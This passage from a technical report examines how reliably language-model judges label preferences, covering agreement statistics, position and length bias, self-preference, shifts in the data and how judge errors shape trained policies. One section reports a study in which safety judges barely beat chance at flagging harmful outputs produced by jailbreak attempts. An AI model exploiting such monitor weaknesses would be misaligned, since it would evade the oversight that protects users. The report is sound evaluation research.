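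Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if one label is much more common than the other. If the judge and the human labelers each choose the same one of two labels 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, and even 94% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.37. The judge may be fine, and the sample may contain too few pairs that could reveal a difference. It is best to report both observed agreement and kappa, along with how often each side chose each label.

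Ties can also distort the comparison. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which experts compared the responses of two models. Agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their agreement rate leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. If there were no ties and both responses were equally likely to win, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so part of the gap probably comes from the judges' trouble with ties.

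### Human agreement as the yardstick

When people disagree with each other, no judge can agree with all of them, so researchers usually compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Karouzos and colleagues reported that their judge agreed with the annotators on an average of 72% of the cooking pairs, slightly less than the annotators agreed with each other. On the engineering pairs, the judge averaged 71%, slightly more than the annotators did. They concluded that the two kinds of agreement were comparable.

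A judge that reaches this level agrees with a typical annotator about as often as another annotator would, at least on the sampled items, but its errors may be more systematic. Suppose a second annotator and a judge each disagree with the first annotator on 25% of pairs. The second annotator's disagreements may have no pattern, while the judge may have chosen the longer response every time it disagreed. A developer that hires many annotators can also expect some of their individual biases to cancel out, whereas a single judge applies its biases to every label.

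Agreement between people is also easy to misuse as a yardstick. Researchers often compare the judge with the majority vote of several people, then compare that agreement rate with the rate between individuals. Suppose three people and a judge are each right on 80% of pairs and make independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 68% of pairs. The majority vote of the three people is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 74% of pairs. The judge appears to be six points better than the people even though it is just as accurate as each of them.

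### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a fairer comparison, in which the judge and a person both have to match the same group of other people. The comparison needs at least three annotators.

1. Set aside one annotator, say Ana.
2. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators agree with the judge, and what share agree with Ana.
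3. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. Items where they do equally well count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share of items is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε. If so, the judge beats Ana.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

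The allowance reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

The size of the allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose that, on 100 items, the judge does at least as well as Ana on 82 and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 88, which puts her six points ahead. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge beats her comfortably, but with an allowance of 0.1, the evidence is too weak to show that it does. The judge gets the most leeway when it replaces experts, because they are expensive to hire. A developer labelling medical answers might well want to give it the least leeway there, since mistakes can do more harm.

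Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying restaurant reviews to scoring images of skin lesions. They tried six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and four ways of prompting them. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompting methods. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two responses and so the closest to preference labelling. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority vote on 68% of its items but beat none of the three experts. This may be partly because about two experts labelled each item, so removing one usually left a single person to compare with. The models are also old by now.

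A judge can pass overall but fail on part of the task. When Calderon and colleagues looked at the skin lesion scores separately, all the models they tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. A developer that uses several principles should therefore test the judge on each one.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and measures agreement among the three before and after. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two annotators. The judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

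They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the judges reasoned in writing before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. One image dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

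The test becomes too easy to pass when people barely agree. It allows the group's agreement to fall by a tenth of human disagreement, which is 0.04 if human agreement is 0.6. If human agreement is only 0.05, the allowed fall is 0.095, more than the agreement itself. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level, which seriously limits the test's use for AI feedback.

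Both tests also treat the annotators' shared opinion as correct, so a judge can pass by repeating a mistake that most people make. A later section covers errors in human labels. If a judge fails, the developer needs separate checks for the errors that judges are known to make in order to find out which ones to fix.

### Position

The order in which a judge reads two responses can affect its verdict. The effect tends to be largest when the responses are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This makes sense because the content then gives the judge less reason to prefer either one. Developers can measure the effect without human labels by swapping the responses and running the judge again.

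Recent judges still often give inconsistent answers when the two responses are swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses containing advertising and were inconsistent 31.4% of the time on average. The most stable judge was inconsistent 24.4% of the time. Long texts seem particularly difficult. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory answers on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

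Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate of 55.4% across four older open models in *Who Judges Matters*. A judge that chose at random would reverse itself on half the pairs, and random mistakes could not push the rate any higher, so a rate above 50% means that the order is driving many of the verdicts.

Judges differ in which position they favour. The models tested by Awuni and colleagues chose the first response 78% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same model's choices were only about four points from an even split between positions. A developer therefore can't apply a standard discount to the first response,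 and has to measure the effect for its own judge and task.

Asking the judge the same question repeatedly will not reveal the problem. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated items, yet their choices were 19 and 12.5 points from an even split. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of an even split, and GPT-5.4 was off by about eight.

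The usual fix for position bias is to run each pair in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did. If a judge is only following position, the two verdicts cancel out and the label becomes a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls, and as Awuni and colleagues point out, a tie may erase a real but weak preference that the order overrides. Soft labels keep some of that preference. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is still 0.6 in favour of A.

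*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts matter less than their rates suggest, because they mostly fall on close pairs, which contribute little to a ranking of models. This is also reassuring for training, because a label near 0.5 is about right when two responses are equally good. But a reversal can also mean the judge missed an important difference, and people have to read some of the reversed pairs to find out how often that happens.

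Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict whichever order the responses appear in. This should make the judge more consistent, but it can still be consistently wrong for another reason, such as being influenced by the responses' length.

### Length and style

Longer responses often contain more useful information, so a judge can do well on ordinary pairs by favouring them. This causes errors when the extra text is padding or the user wants something short.

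Norman and colleagues found little sign that judges favor longer answers. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, on a scale where 1 would mean that length fully predicted the verdict. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one instruction to the judge and one set of fairly ordinary pairs. The correlation also doesn't separate good long answers from bad ones, so a judge could overrate length in some cases without it showing in the average.

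A harder test uses pairs in which the more attractive response is the worse one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 open-weight judges (models anyone can download) on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark built from such pairs. Even after averaging over both orders, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, and 72% of them did worse than chance. On the easy part, the median judge scored 89%. Always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, so many of the judges were probably choosing the longer one. The panel included some very small models and no commercial ones, which may partly explain why the result looks so much worse than that of Norman and colleagues.

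Averaging over both orders lowered the judges' accuracy here, from 48.3% to 45.6%. Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that errors due to position had been hiding some of the errors due to length. Fixing only one of two systematic errors can therefore make a judge's labels worse.

A common remedy is to adjust the overall result for length, as Lee and colleagues did for their summaries. This corrects the average but doesn't change the individual labels used in training. Another is to compare responses of similar length. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this on a balanced subset of the adversarial pairs, and the judges still scored only 48.2%, so something besides length was misleading them.

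Style is an obvious candidate, but it is harder to measure because it covers formatting, tone and vocabulary. Mukherjee and Sitaram grouped formatting and word choice with length and position among nine surface features, so they report no separate figure for style.

Karouzos and colleagues trained small models on news summaries written by a larger model. The judge, GPT-5-nano, had preferred the larger model's summaries to the original human-written ones in 96.5% of a sample of pairs, and it later gave most of the small models very high scores. But these models had learned to summarise articles on food trends, a Greek island and football rules with the same template, beginning "The article discusses". Each summary might look good in a single comparison, and the repetition only becomes obvious when someone reads several in a row. The human check covered answers to questions but not summaries,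 so it is unclear how far people would have agreed with the judge about them. People checking for errors of style need to read many preferred responses together as well as individual pairs.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a more experimental remedy, a small classifier trained to predict human labels from a judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the pair). On the adversarial pairs, the classifier agreed with people 84.6% of the time. Some of that agreement came from learning that shorter responses usually win on this benchmark. After they removed the influence of the nine surface features, agreement was still 68.6%, well above that of the judges' own verdicts. The activations apparently contained some information about human preferences that the verdicts did not reflect. The method needs human labels for similar pairs and access to the judge's activations, so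 developers can't use it with most commercial judges.

### Favouring related models

A judge may also favour its own responses, or those of models from the same family. This is hard to measure because those responses may really be better.

Awuni and colleagues addressed this by comparing different judges' assessments of the same responses. They used four families of open models, and no judge assessed its own answers. In the table, support is the share of comparisons a family won, with ties counting as half a win.

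| Family | Support from the judge in the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Llama figures do not quite add up because of rounding.

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families by the same amount once the comparison allows for the strength of each family's answers. Comparing support rates without this adjustment would have been badly misleading, because Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62% support and the other three families 46% on average, which would suggest 16 points of favouritism. The Yi judge supported Yi about as much as the others, which would suggest no favouritism.

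Familiarity may explain much of a judge's preference for responses from its own model family. On average, a judge assigned each token about twice the probability when the response came from its own family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable the text was, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They caution that this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after controlling for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores, while Llama 3 8B gave its own lower ones. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant self-preference in any of the three families it tested, including Qwen3 and Llama. Developers shouldn't assume that a given judge has this error, or that its size is fixed.

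Hiding the models' names may do little to stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the names reduced this effect by only about 8%, presumably because the judges were responding to the text itself. Removing the written rubric did not weaken the effect.

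The other common fix is to choose a judge from a different family than the policy. This is sensible, but models with different names can still be closely related. Developers often train a policy on text written by another company's model, so the policy's responses may resemble what a judge from that company would write. The new judge will also have other preferences.

### Several judges voting

Developers sometimes use a panel of judges and take the majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs, independently, the majority is wrong on only 10.4%. If all three are wrong on the same pairs, the majority is still wrong on 20%.

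Voting can even amplify a bias that most judges share, such as a tendency to pick the longer response. On the adversarial pairs used by Mukherjee and Sitaram, the average judge was right 45.6% of the time. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 43% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

Judges are likely to share errors, since they learn from similar text and often from each other's outputs. Mixing model families helps with favouritism towards any one family, but not with a preference they all share. Awuni and colleagues' four-family panel matched the human choice on only 57.1% of the pairs where two annotators agreed, even though each judge saw both orders. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched 42.1%. These were older models, but mixing families and using both orders did not make the panel reliable.

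The choice of judges also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented the families equally. A unanimous vote therefore cannot replace human labels.

### Where judges do well

Judges have improved most at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on three public benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench records experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled by correctness. RewardBench, designed for preference models, has 2,981 pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. A preference model passes an item by scoring the chosen response higher, and a judge passes by picking it. The table shows agreement rates for five of the judges.

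| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6's agreement was 29 points higher than GPT-4o's on JudgeBench, but less than two points higher on MT-Bench. The most likely reason is that people's disagreements limit how high a judge can score on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time when Calderon and colleagues counted ties.

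Success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which tests whether a judge can predict what people like, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether it can tell which answer is right. All three benchmarks are public, so some judges may have seen the items in training. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how useful a preference model is.

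A judge with tools can run a program from a response to see whether it works, or search the web to check a claim. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that had such tools with widely used judges that did not. The gains were clearest for advanced coding, and the tools also helped with long factual answers, but results on advanced mathematics were mixed. Findeis (2026) also concludes in his thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, that tools often but not always improve performance. Because tools make labelling slower and more expensive, it makes sense to use them mainly on responses that contain something to verify.

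### When the answer can be verified

Human labels are the wrong standard when there is a reliable way to check the answer. Suppose one response is a neat program that crashes when the input is empty, and the other is an untidy program that works. A person who only reads the code may prefer the neat one. If the judge runs both and chooses the one that works, a comparison with the human label will count this as a mistake, and tuning the judge to match people will make the judge worse.

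For such items, the developer should compare the judge with test results, a known solution or a trusted source. It may not need a judge for correctness, as in Olmo 3's training on mathematics and code. People still need to check that the tests are right, because a program can pass a poor set of tests and then fail in use.

Many responses are only partly verifiable. Tests can show that a program runs, but not that its explanation suits a beginner. A web search can confirm each claim in an answer about a medicine without revealing that the answer left out the most important warning. The developer can compare the judge's labels with verified results on the parts that can be checked and with human labels on the rest, and should report the two scores separately. Otherwise a high score on facts could hide poor agreement with people on everything else.

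## When the data differ from what the judge was checked on

An agreement rate describes how a judge performs on a particular set of prompts and responses. If the set changes, the rate can change, even when the judge and its instructions stay the same.

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. The developer checks it on a test set with few hard pairs, then uses it to label a working set with many.

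| | Share of hard pairs | Calculation | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% | 87% |
| Working set | 70% | 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% | 69% |

The developer expects people to disagree with about one label in eight, but people would disagree with nearly one in three. The judge is no worse than before on either kind of pair.

The mix of easy and hard pairs can also affect which judge looks best. Suppose a rival judge agrees with people on 84% of easy pairs and 75% of hard ones. It scores 83% on the test set, so the developer rejects it. But on the working set it would have scored 78%, compared with 69% for the judge the developer chose.

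Here the agreement rate on each kind of pair stays fixed, so a developer that knows both rates and the new mix can calculate the new overall rate. The rates themselves can also change. A judge might agree with people on 90% of easy questions when one model writes the responses and on 80% of the same questions when another model does. A developer can't calculate this change from the old results, so people have to label some of the new responses.

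### Newer models writing the responses

Developers often replace the models that write the responses but may keep the same judge through several generations of them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how this affects judges given extra training on labelled pairs. They trained three open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer to olympiad-style mathematics problems.

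Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the style of a better model. The labels came from known solutions. The answers came from an older group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues trained one version of each judge on the older models' answers and another on the newer models'.

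They then tested both versions on problems that neither had seen in training. A judge scored a point only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for the largest judge when trained with DPO.

| Version of the judge | Score on older models' answers | Score on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
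| Trained on older models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues defined several measures from scores like these:

- **Future-proofing** is the change in an older judge's score when it moves from older to newer answers. Here it is 65.4 − 68.6, or −3.2 points.
- **Refresh advantage** is how much better a retrained judge does than the older judge on newer answers. Here it is a little over 4 points.
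- **Backward compatibility** is the difference between the retrained judge and the older one on older answers. Here it is 66.3 − 68.6, or −2.3 points.

When the mathematics test was repeated for nine combinations of judge and training method, future-proofing was negative in all nine, with losses of 0.9 to 6.2 points. The refresh advantage was always positive, ranging from a negligible 0.3 points to 7.6. Backward compatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points, so a retrained judge could usually replace the old one without much loss.

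The future-proofing figures probably overstate the effect of outdated training data on the judges. The version with no extra training also did 2.7 points worse on the newer answers, although it had never been tuned to the older ones. Most of the 3.2-point loss may therefore have come from the newer answers being harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. The refresh advantage is better evidence that the training data had gone out of date, since it compares two judges on the same answers. Whatever the cause of the loss, a developer has to account for it, because an agreement rate measured on the older answers is too high for the newer ones.

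Judges' scores dropped more on new questions than on answers from new models. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on fresh answers to problems from its training set and on answers to problems it had never seen. Scores were lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to ten points. The largest judge, trained with DPO on newer answers, fell from 79.1% to 69.7%. The two sets of problems were about equally hard for the same model without extra training, so the gap seems to come from the training. A developer that checks a fine-tuned judge on prompts from its training set will therefore overestimate how well it does on unseen prompts, even if every response is new.

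Giving the old judge some further training on newer answers is cheaper than training a new one. Singh and colleagues conclude that, for two of the three judges, this removes most of the benefit of starting again. The scores they list don't support this very well. Further training raised the largest judge's score on newer answers from 65.4% to 66.1%, well short of the 69.7% it reached when they trained it on those answers from the start.

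The effect also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology, Singh and colleagues found future-proofing losses of less than two points. All these tests used questions with a known answer and fairly small judges, so they provide little evidence about whether a large general-purpose model would have the same trouble with, for example, the tone of newer models' responses.

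### Unusual and adversarial outputs

Safety testers try to make a model break its rules, and the outputs can look very different from ordinary ones. Some are garbled, and others seem to comply with a harmful request without providing anything useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether specialised safety judges can still recognise harmful content in such outputs.

The researchers started with 100 harmful requests and collected outputs from four open models. People scored 6,642 of these outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. They labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid other people to label the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the decisions about whether an output was harmful.

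They compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges built for safety work: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. For the main comparison they used a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. The judges' overall accuracy was mostly between 51% and 59%.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the output. When the researchers gave the models the harmful requests without disguising them, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

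A judge can do badly on a yes-or-no test because it is too strict or too lenient, even if it ranks the outputs roughly correctly. The researchers therefore calculated the probability that a judge would give a randomly chosen harmful output a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For JailJudge on Llama's outputs, this ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), depending on the type of attack. This is worrying for preference labelling, which also depends on ranking two responses correctly. However, a preference label compares responses to the same prompt, which the researchers did not test directly.

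The results are much weaker evidence against safety judges in general, because people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This was reasonable because most attacks fail, and people would otherwise have spent their time reading obvious refusals, but it removed most of the easy cases. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 99% of 900 obvious refusals and 55% of 100 flagged outputs. Its overall accuracy is 94.6%, so a judge can score very well in ordinary validation and still be nearly useless on flagged outputs.

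Accuracy also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless outputs. Human labelers marked only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs (22%) as harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have scored 78% on the full set and 50% on the balanced subset. A developer's own data would have a different mix, so neither figure gives the accuracy the developer would see there.

The choice of judges also limits how widely the result applies. All four are specialised models, and the HarmBench classifier is based on Llama 2, which came out in 2023. The researchers left out proprietary models, partly because companies suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for judging. A current frontier model might do much better.

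Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The human labelers counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. A judge that counts only real danger as harm could reasonably label the same output harmless. New training data would not fix such a mismatch between written principles unless it taught the judge the intended definition.

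Even so, *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that these errors can change a conclusion. In one comparison, the attack that appeared most successful became the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because for some types of request the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

The judges were more accurate on some requests than on others. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests with the highest accuracy, the average rose to 70%. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the requests after seeing the results. The differences in accuracy could still help a developer decide which kinds of request to leave to a judge and which to have people read.

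### Other languages, places and professions

A judge's agreement with one group of people is weak evidence that it will agree with another, especially when the work depends on local knowledge. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared five judges with doctors in Rwanda at assessing answers to questions from community health workers, who provide basic care in villages.

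The study used 524 question-answer pairs, 416 assessed in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. For each question, the doctors rated answers from a Rwandan clinician and up to five language models, about 3,000 responses in total. They scored every response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, missing information, possible harm, local context and demographic bias. Two doctors scored each response separately, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point.

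Williams and colleagues gave the judges the same criteria and four examples of human scoring. They counted a judge as matching the doctors on a criterion if they could be at least 95% confident that its average score was within 0.2 points of the doctors' average.

| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | Usual error | Change in gap from doctors in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | +0.05 |
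| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | −0.13 |

The last column is in points on the five-point scale, and a positive number means the judge's scores were further from the doctors' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English. The figure for Gemini is uncertain enough that there may be no difference between the two languages.

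Claude's result shows why an average over all the criteria can mislead. Claude was slightly too harsh on some criteria and slightly too lenient on others, so its errors partly cancelled out and its overall scores were fairly close to the doctors'. A developer that looked only at the overall score could conclude that Claude was a good substitute for the doctors, even though it failed to match them on seven of the 11 criteria.

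The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. Nearly all the judges gave every response a perfect score, although the doctors thought some responses were biased. Local context seems closely related but did not cause the same problem.

For preference labels, some of these errors matter more than others. If GPT-5 takes half a point off every response, it will still rank responses in the same order as the doctors. But if a judge gives every response full marks for avoiding bias, its labels will contain no information about demographic bias.

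Matching the doctors' average score is also fairly weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge can have the right average while scoring the wrong responses highly. On individual responses, the judges agreed poorly with the doctors whose opinions they were supposed to reproduce, and much more with one another. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges.

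Williams and colleagues also combined the judges into panels. The best panel matched the doctors on five criteria, only one more than Claude alone. They chose its weights to fit these same doctors' scores, so it might do worse with other doctors. A panel that gave every judge equal weight matched on only one criterion, but its overall gap from the doctors barely changed with the move to Kinyarwanda.

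Most judges' results changed little between languages, and GPT-OSS improved. The questions differed between the two languages, which could explain some of the change. MedGemma, a model designed for medicine, had the largest loss, so training for a profession evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will work in every language its members use.

Williams and colleagues can't establish that the match was poor because the judges lacked information about Rwanda, since they did not run the same judges against doctors in another country. The judges might have done just as badly with doctors in London, because the criteria are difficult or because average scores are a poor fit for individual opinions. The doctors also came from a single hospital, and most had only three years of experience, so they can't represent every clinician in Rwanda.

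The prompt was also fairly basic. Williams and colleagues suggest that Rwandan clinical guidelines, information about local diseases and more worked examples could narrow the gap. This seems likely for some criteria, since the doctors knew things that the judges had not been told. A developer that adds this material has to check the judge again, because better guidance on local medicines may not improve its assessment of demographic bias.

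### Where judges held up

New data do not always cause a serious drop in agreement. The judge used by Karouzos and colleagues agreed with volunteers about as often on engineering questions as on cooking questions. But the samples were small, and neither subject was likely to be new to a general-purpose model. Both sets of questions also came from Reddit, where people write in a similar style on both subjects.

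The cooking answers did reveal a subtler problem. A model trained on engineering preferences explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey mainly as a way to control fat, smoke and burning, while models trained on cooking material wrote more about flavour and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge accepted both styles as helpful because both gave logical reasons, so its scores may undervalue the style of a particular profession. Their volunteers did not need expertise in cooking or engineering, so the human check might have missed the same thing. A developer who wants answers that sound right to cooks should include cooks among the people checking them.

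The evidence from medicine is stronger. In the 2025 preprint *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini scored clinical summaries using criteria that researchers had previously validated with human raters. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely raters' scores match, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability was also high on a second medical summarisation task, but moving from one kind of medical summary to another is a much smaller change than moving to a new language or health system.

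General reasoning models did better in that study than models trained specifically for the task. Singh and colleagues found almost the opposite in mathematics, where extra training raised their largest judge's score from about 41% to 69%, even on unfamiliar problems. Specialised training can help a lot, but a developer can't assume a specialised judge will do better on new data than a general one.

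Williams and colleagues contrast their results with those of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, where GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria examined. In HealthBench, clinicians had written specific requirements for each case, such as naming the right medicine and dose, and the judge only had to decide whether a response met them. In Rwanda, the judges applied the same broad criteria to every question and gave scores from 1 to 5. Specific requirements may make a judge less dependent on local knowledge, because the clinicians have put much of that knowledge into the text. But they take a lot more human work, and someone has to write new ones for each new kind of case.

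### Checking the data in use

A sample that once matched the data the judge labels can go out of date, so people should label current prompts and recent responses from the models in use. Public benchmarks can help a developer narrow down a list of judges, but their pairs may be easier than the developer's own or cover different subjects.

The sample also has to include cases that an automatic filter would leave out. If people read only the responses a judge flagged, they can estimate how many flags are false alarms, but they learn nothing about the harmful responses it missed. If they read only pairs on which several judges agree, they miss the cases where the judges are most uncertain. A filter is a sensible way to find difficult examples, as long as people also label some randomly chosen pairs from the rest.

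Developers should report results separately for groups in which the judge might behave differently. The data can be grouped, for example, by the model that wrote the response, the subject, the language or the principle being applied. Ideally, developers should choose the main groups before looking at the results, because with enough small groups, at least one is likely to look alarming by chance.

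Small groups usually need extra labels. Suppose 95% of a developer's prompts are in English and 5% are in Kinyarwanda, and the judge agrees with people on 85% of the English pairs and 55% of the Kinyarwanda ones. Overall agreement is 83.5%, which would hide the low agreement on Kinyarwanda. A random sample of 200 pairs would contain only about ten in Kinyarwanda, too few for a useful estimate of agreement in that language.

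The developer could instead label 100 pairs in each language and report both rates. To estimate overall agreement, it should weight each rate by that language's share of the prompts. An unweighted average would be 70%, far too low for this mix. A later section covers how many labels different checks need and how to correct for changes in the data.

The people who supply the labels should understand the group they are checking. Someone who can translate a Kinyarwanda answer may not know which medicines a village clinic stocks, and a doctor from another country may not notice advice that assumes a patient can afford a private hospital. If the judge does badly in one group, the developer can have people label that group's pairs, write more specific principles for the group or leave the pairs out of training. The developer can keep using the judge for groups in which it does well.

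A developer should repeat the check when it changes the model writing the responses, introduces the product in a new country or starts serving a different profession. As the next section discusses, agreement can also shift during a single training run because the policy's responses change as it learns. The old check is still useful for comparison, but it no longer gives the current agreement rate.

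To find the cause of a drop in agreement, the developer can change one part of the data at a time. It could give the old prompts to the new model and have people label a sample of the resulting pairs. If agreement falls, the new responses are probably responsible. It could also give new prompts to the old model, which would show whether the prompts lower agreement. Running both tests takes two sets of human labels, so it makes most sense when the developer has to choose between retraining the judge on newer responses and rewriting its principles for new subjects.

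A developer can look for some warning signs without human labels by comparing the old and new data on response length, subject, language and how often the judge changes its verdict when the responses swap places. A large difference is a good reason to do the next human check sooner. Finding no large difference is only mildly reassuring, since two sets of medical answers can match in length, language and subject while one contains many more convincing mistakes.

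## How labelling errors become trained behaviour

Two judges that agree with people equally often can produce very different policies, depending on whether their mistakes follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

Suppose judge A gives the wrong label on a random 20% of pairs, and people prefer specific answers to vague ones 90% of the time. Judge A keeps 80% of those preferences and reverses 20% of the opposite ones, so its labels favour specific answers 74% of the time (0.72 + 0.02). In general:

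share in the labels = 0.2 + 0.6 × true share.

A true share of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.6 becomes 0.56, and 0.5 is unchanged. Every preference moves towards an even split but none crosses it, so a preference model trained on these labels still ranks the answers correctly. When the true share is 0.9, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.0, and the developer needs more labels to learn it reliably.

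Judge B is also wrong on 20% of pairs, but only where the shorter answer is better. Such pairs make up 30% of the total, and judge B picks the longer answer in two thirds of them. For simplicity, suppose that people all agree on which answer is better.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels overall | 80% | 80% |
| Correct labels where the longer answer is better (70% of pairs) | 80% | 100% |
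| Correct labels where the shorter answer is better (30% of pairs) | 80% | 33% |
| Worse answers from a policy that always gives the higher-scoring one | 0% | 30% |

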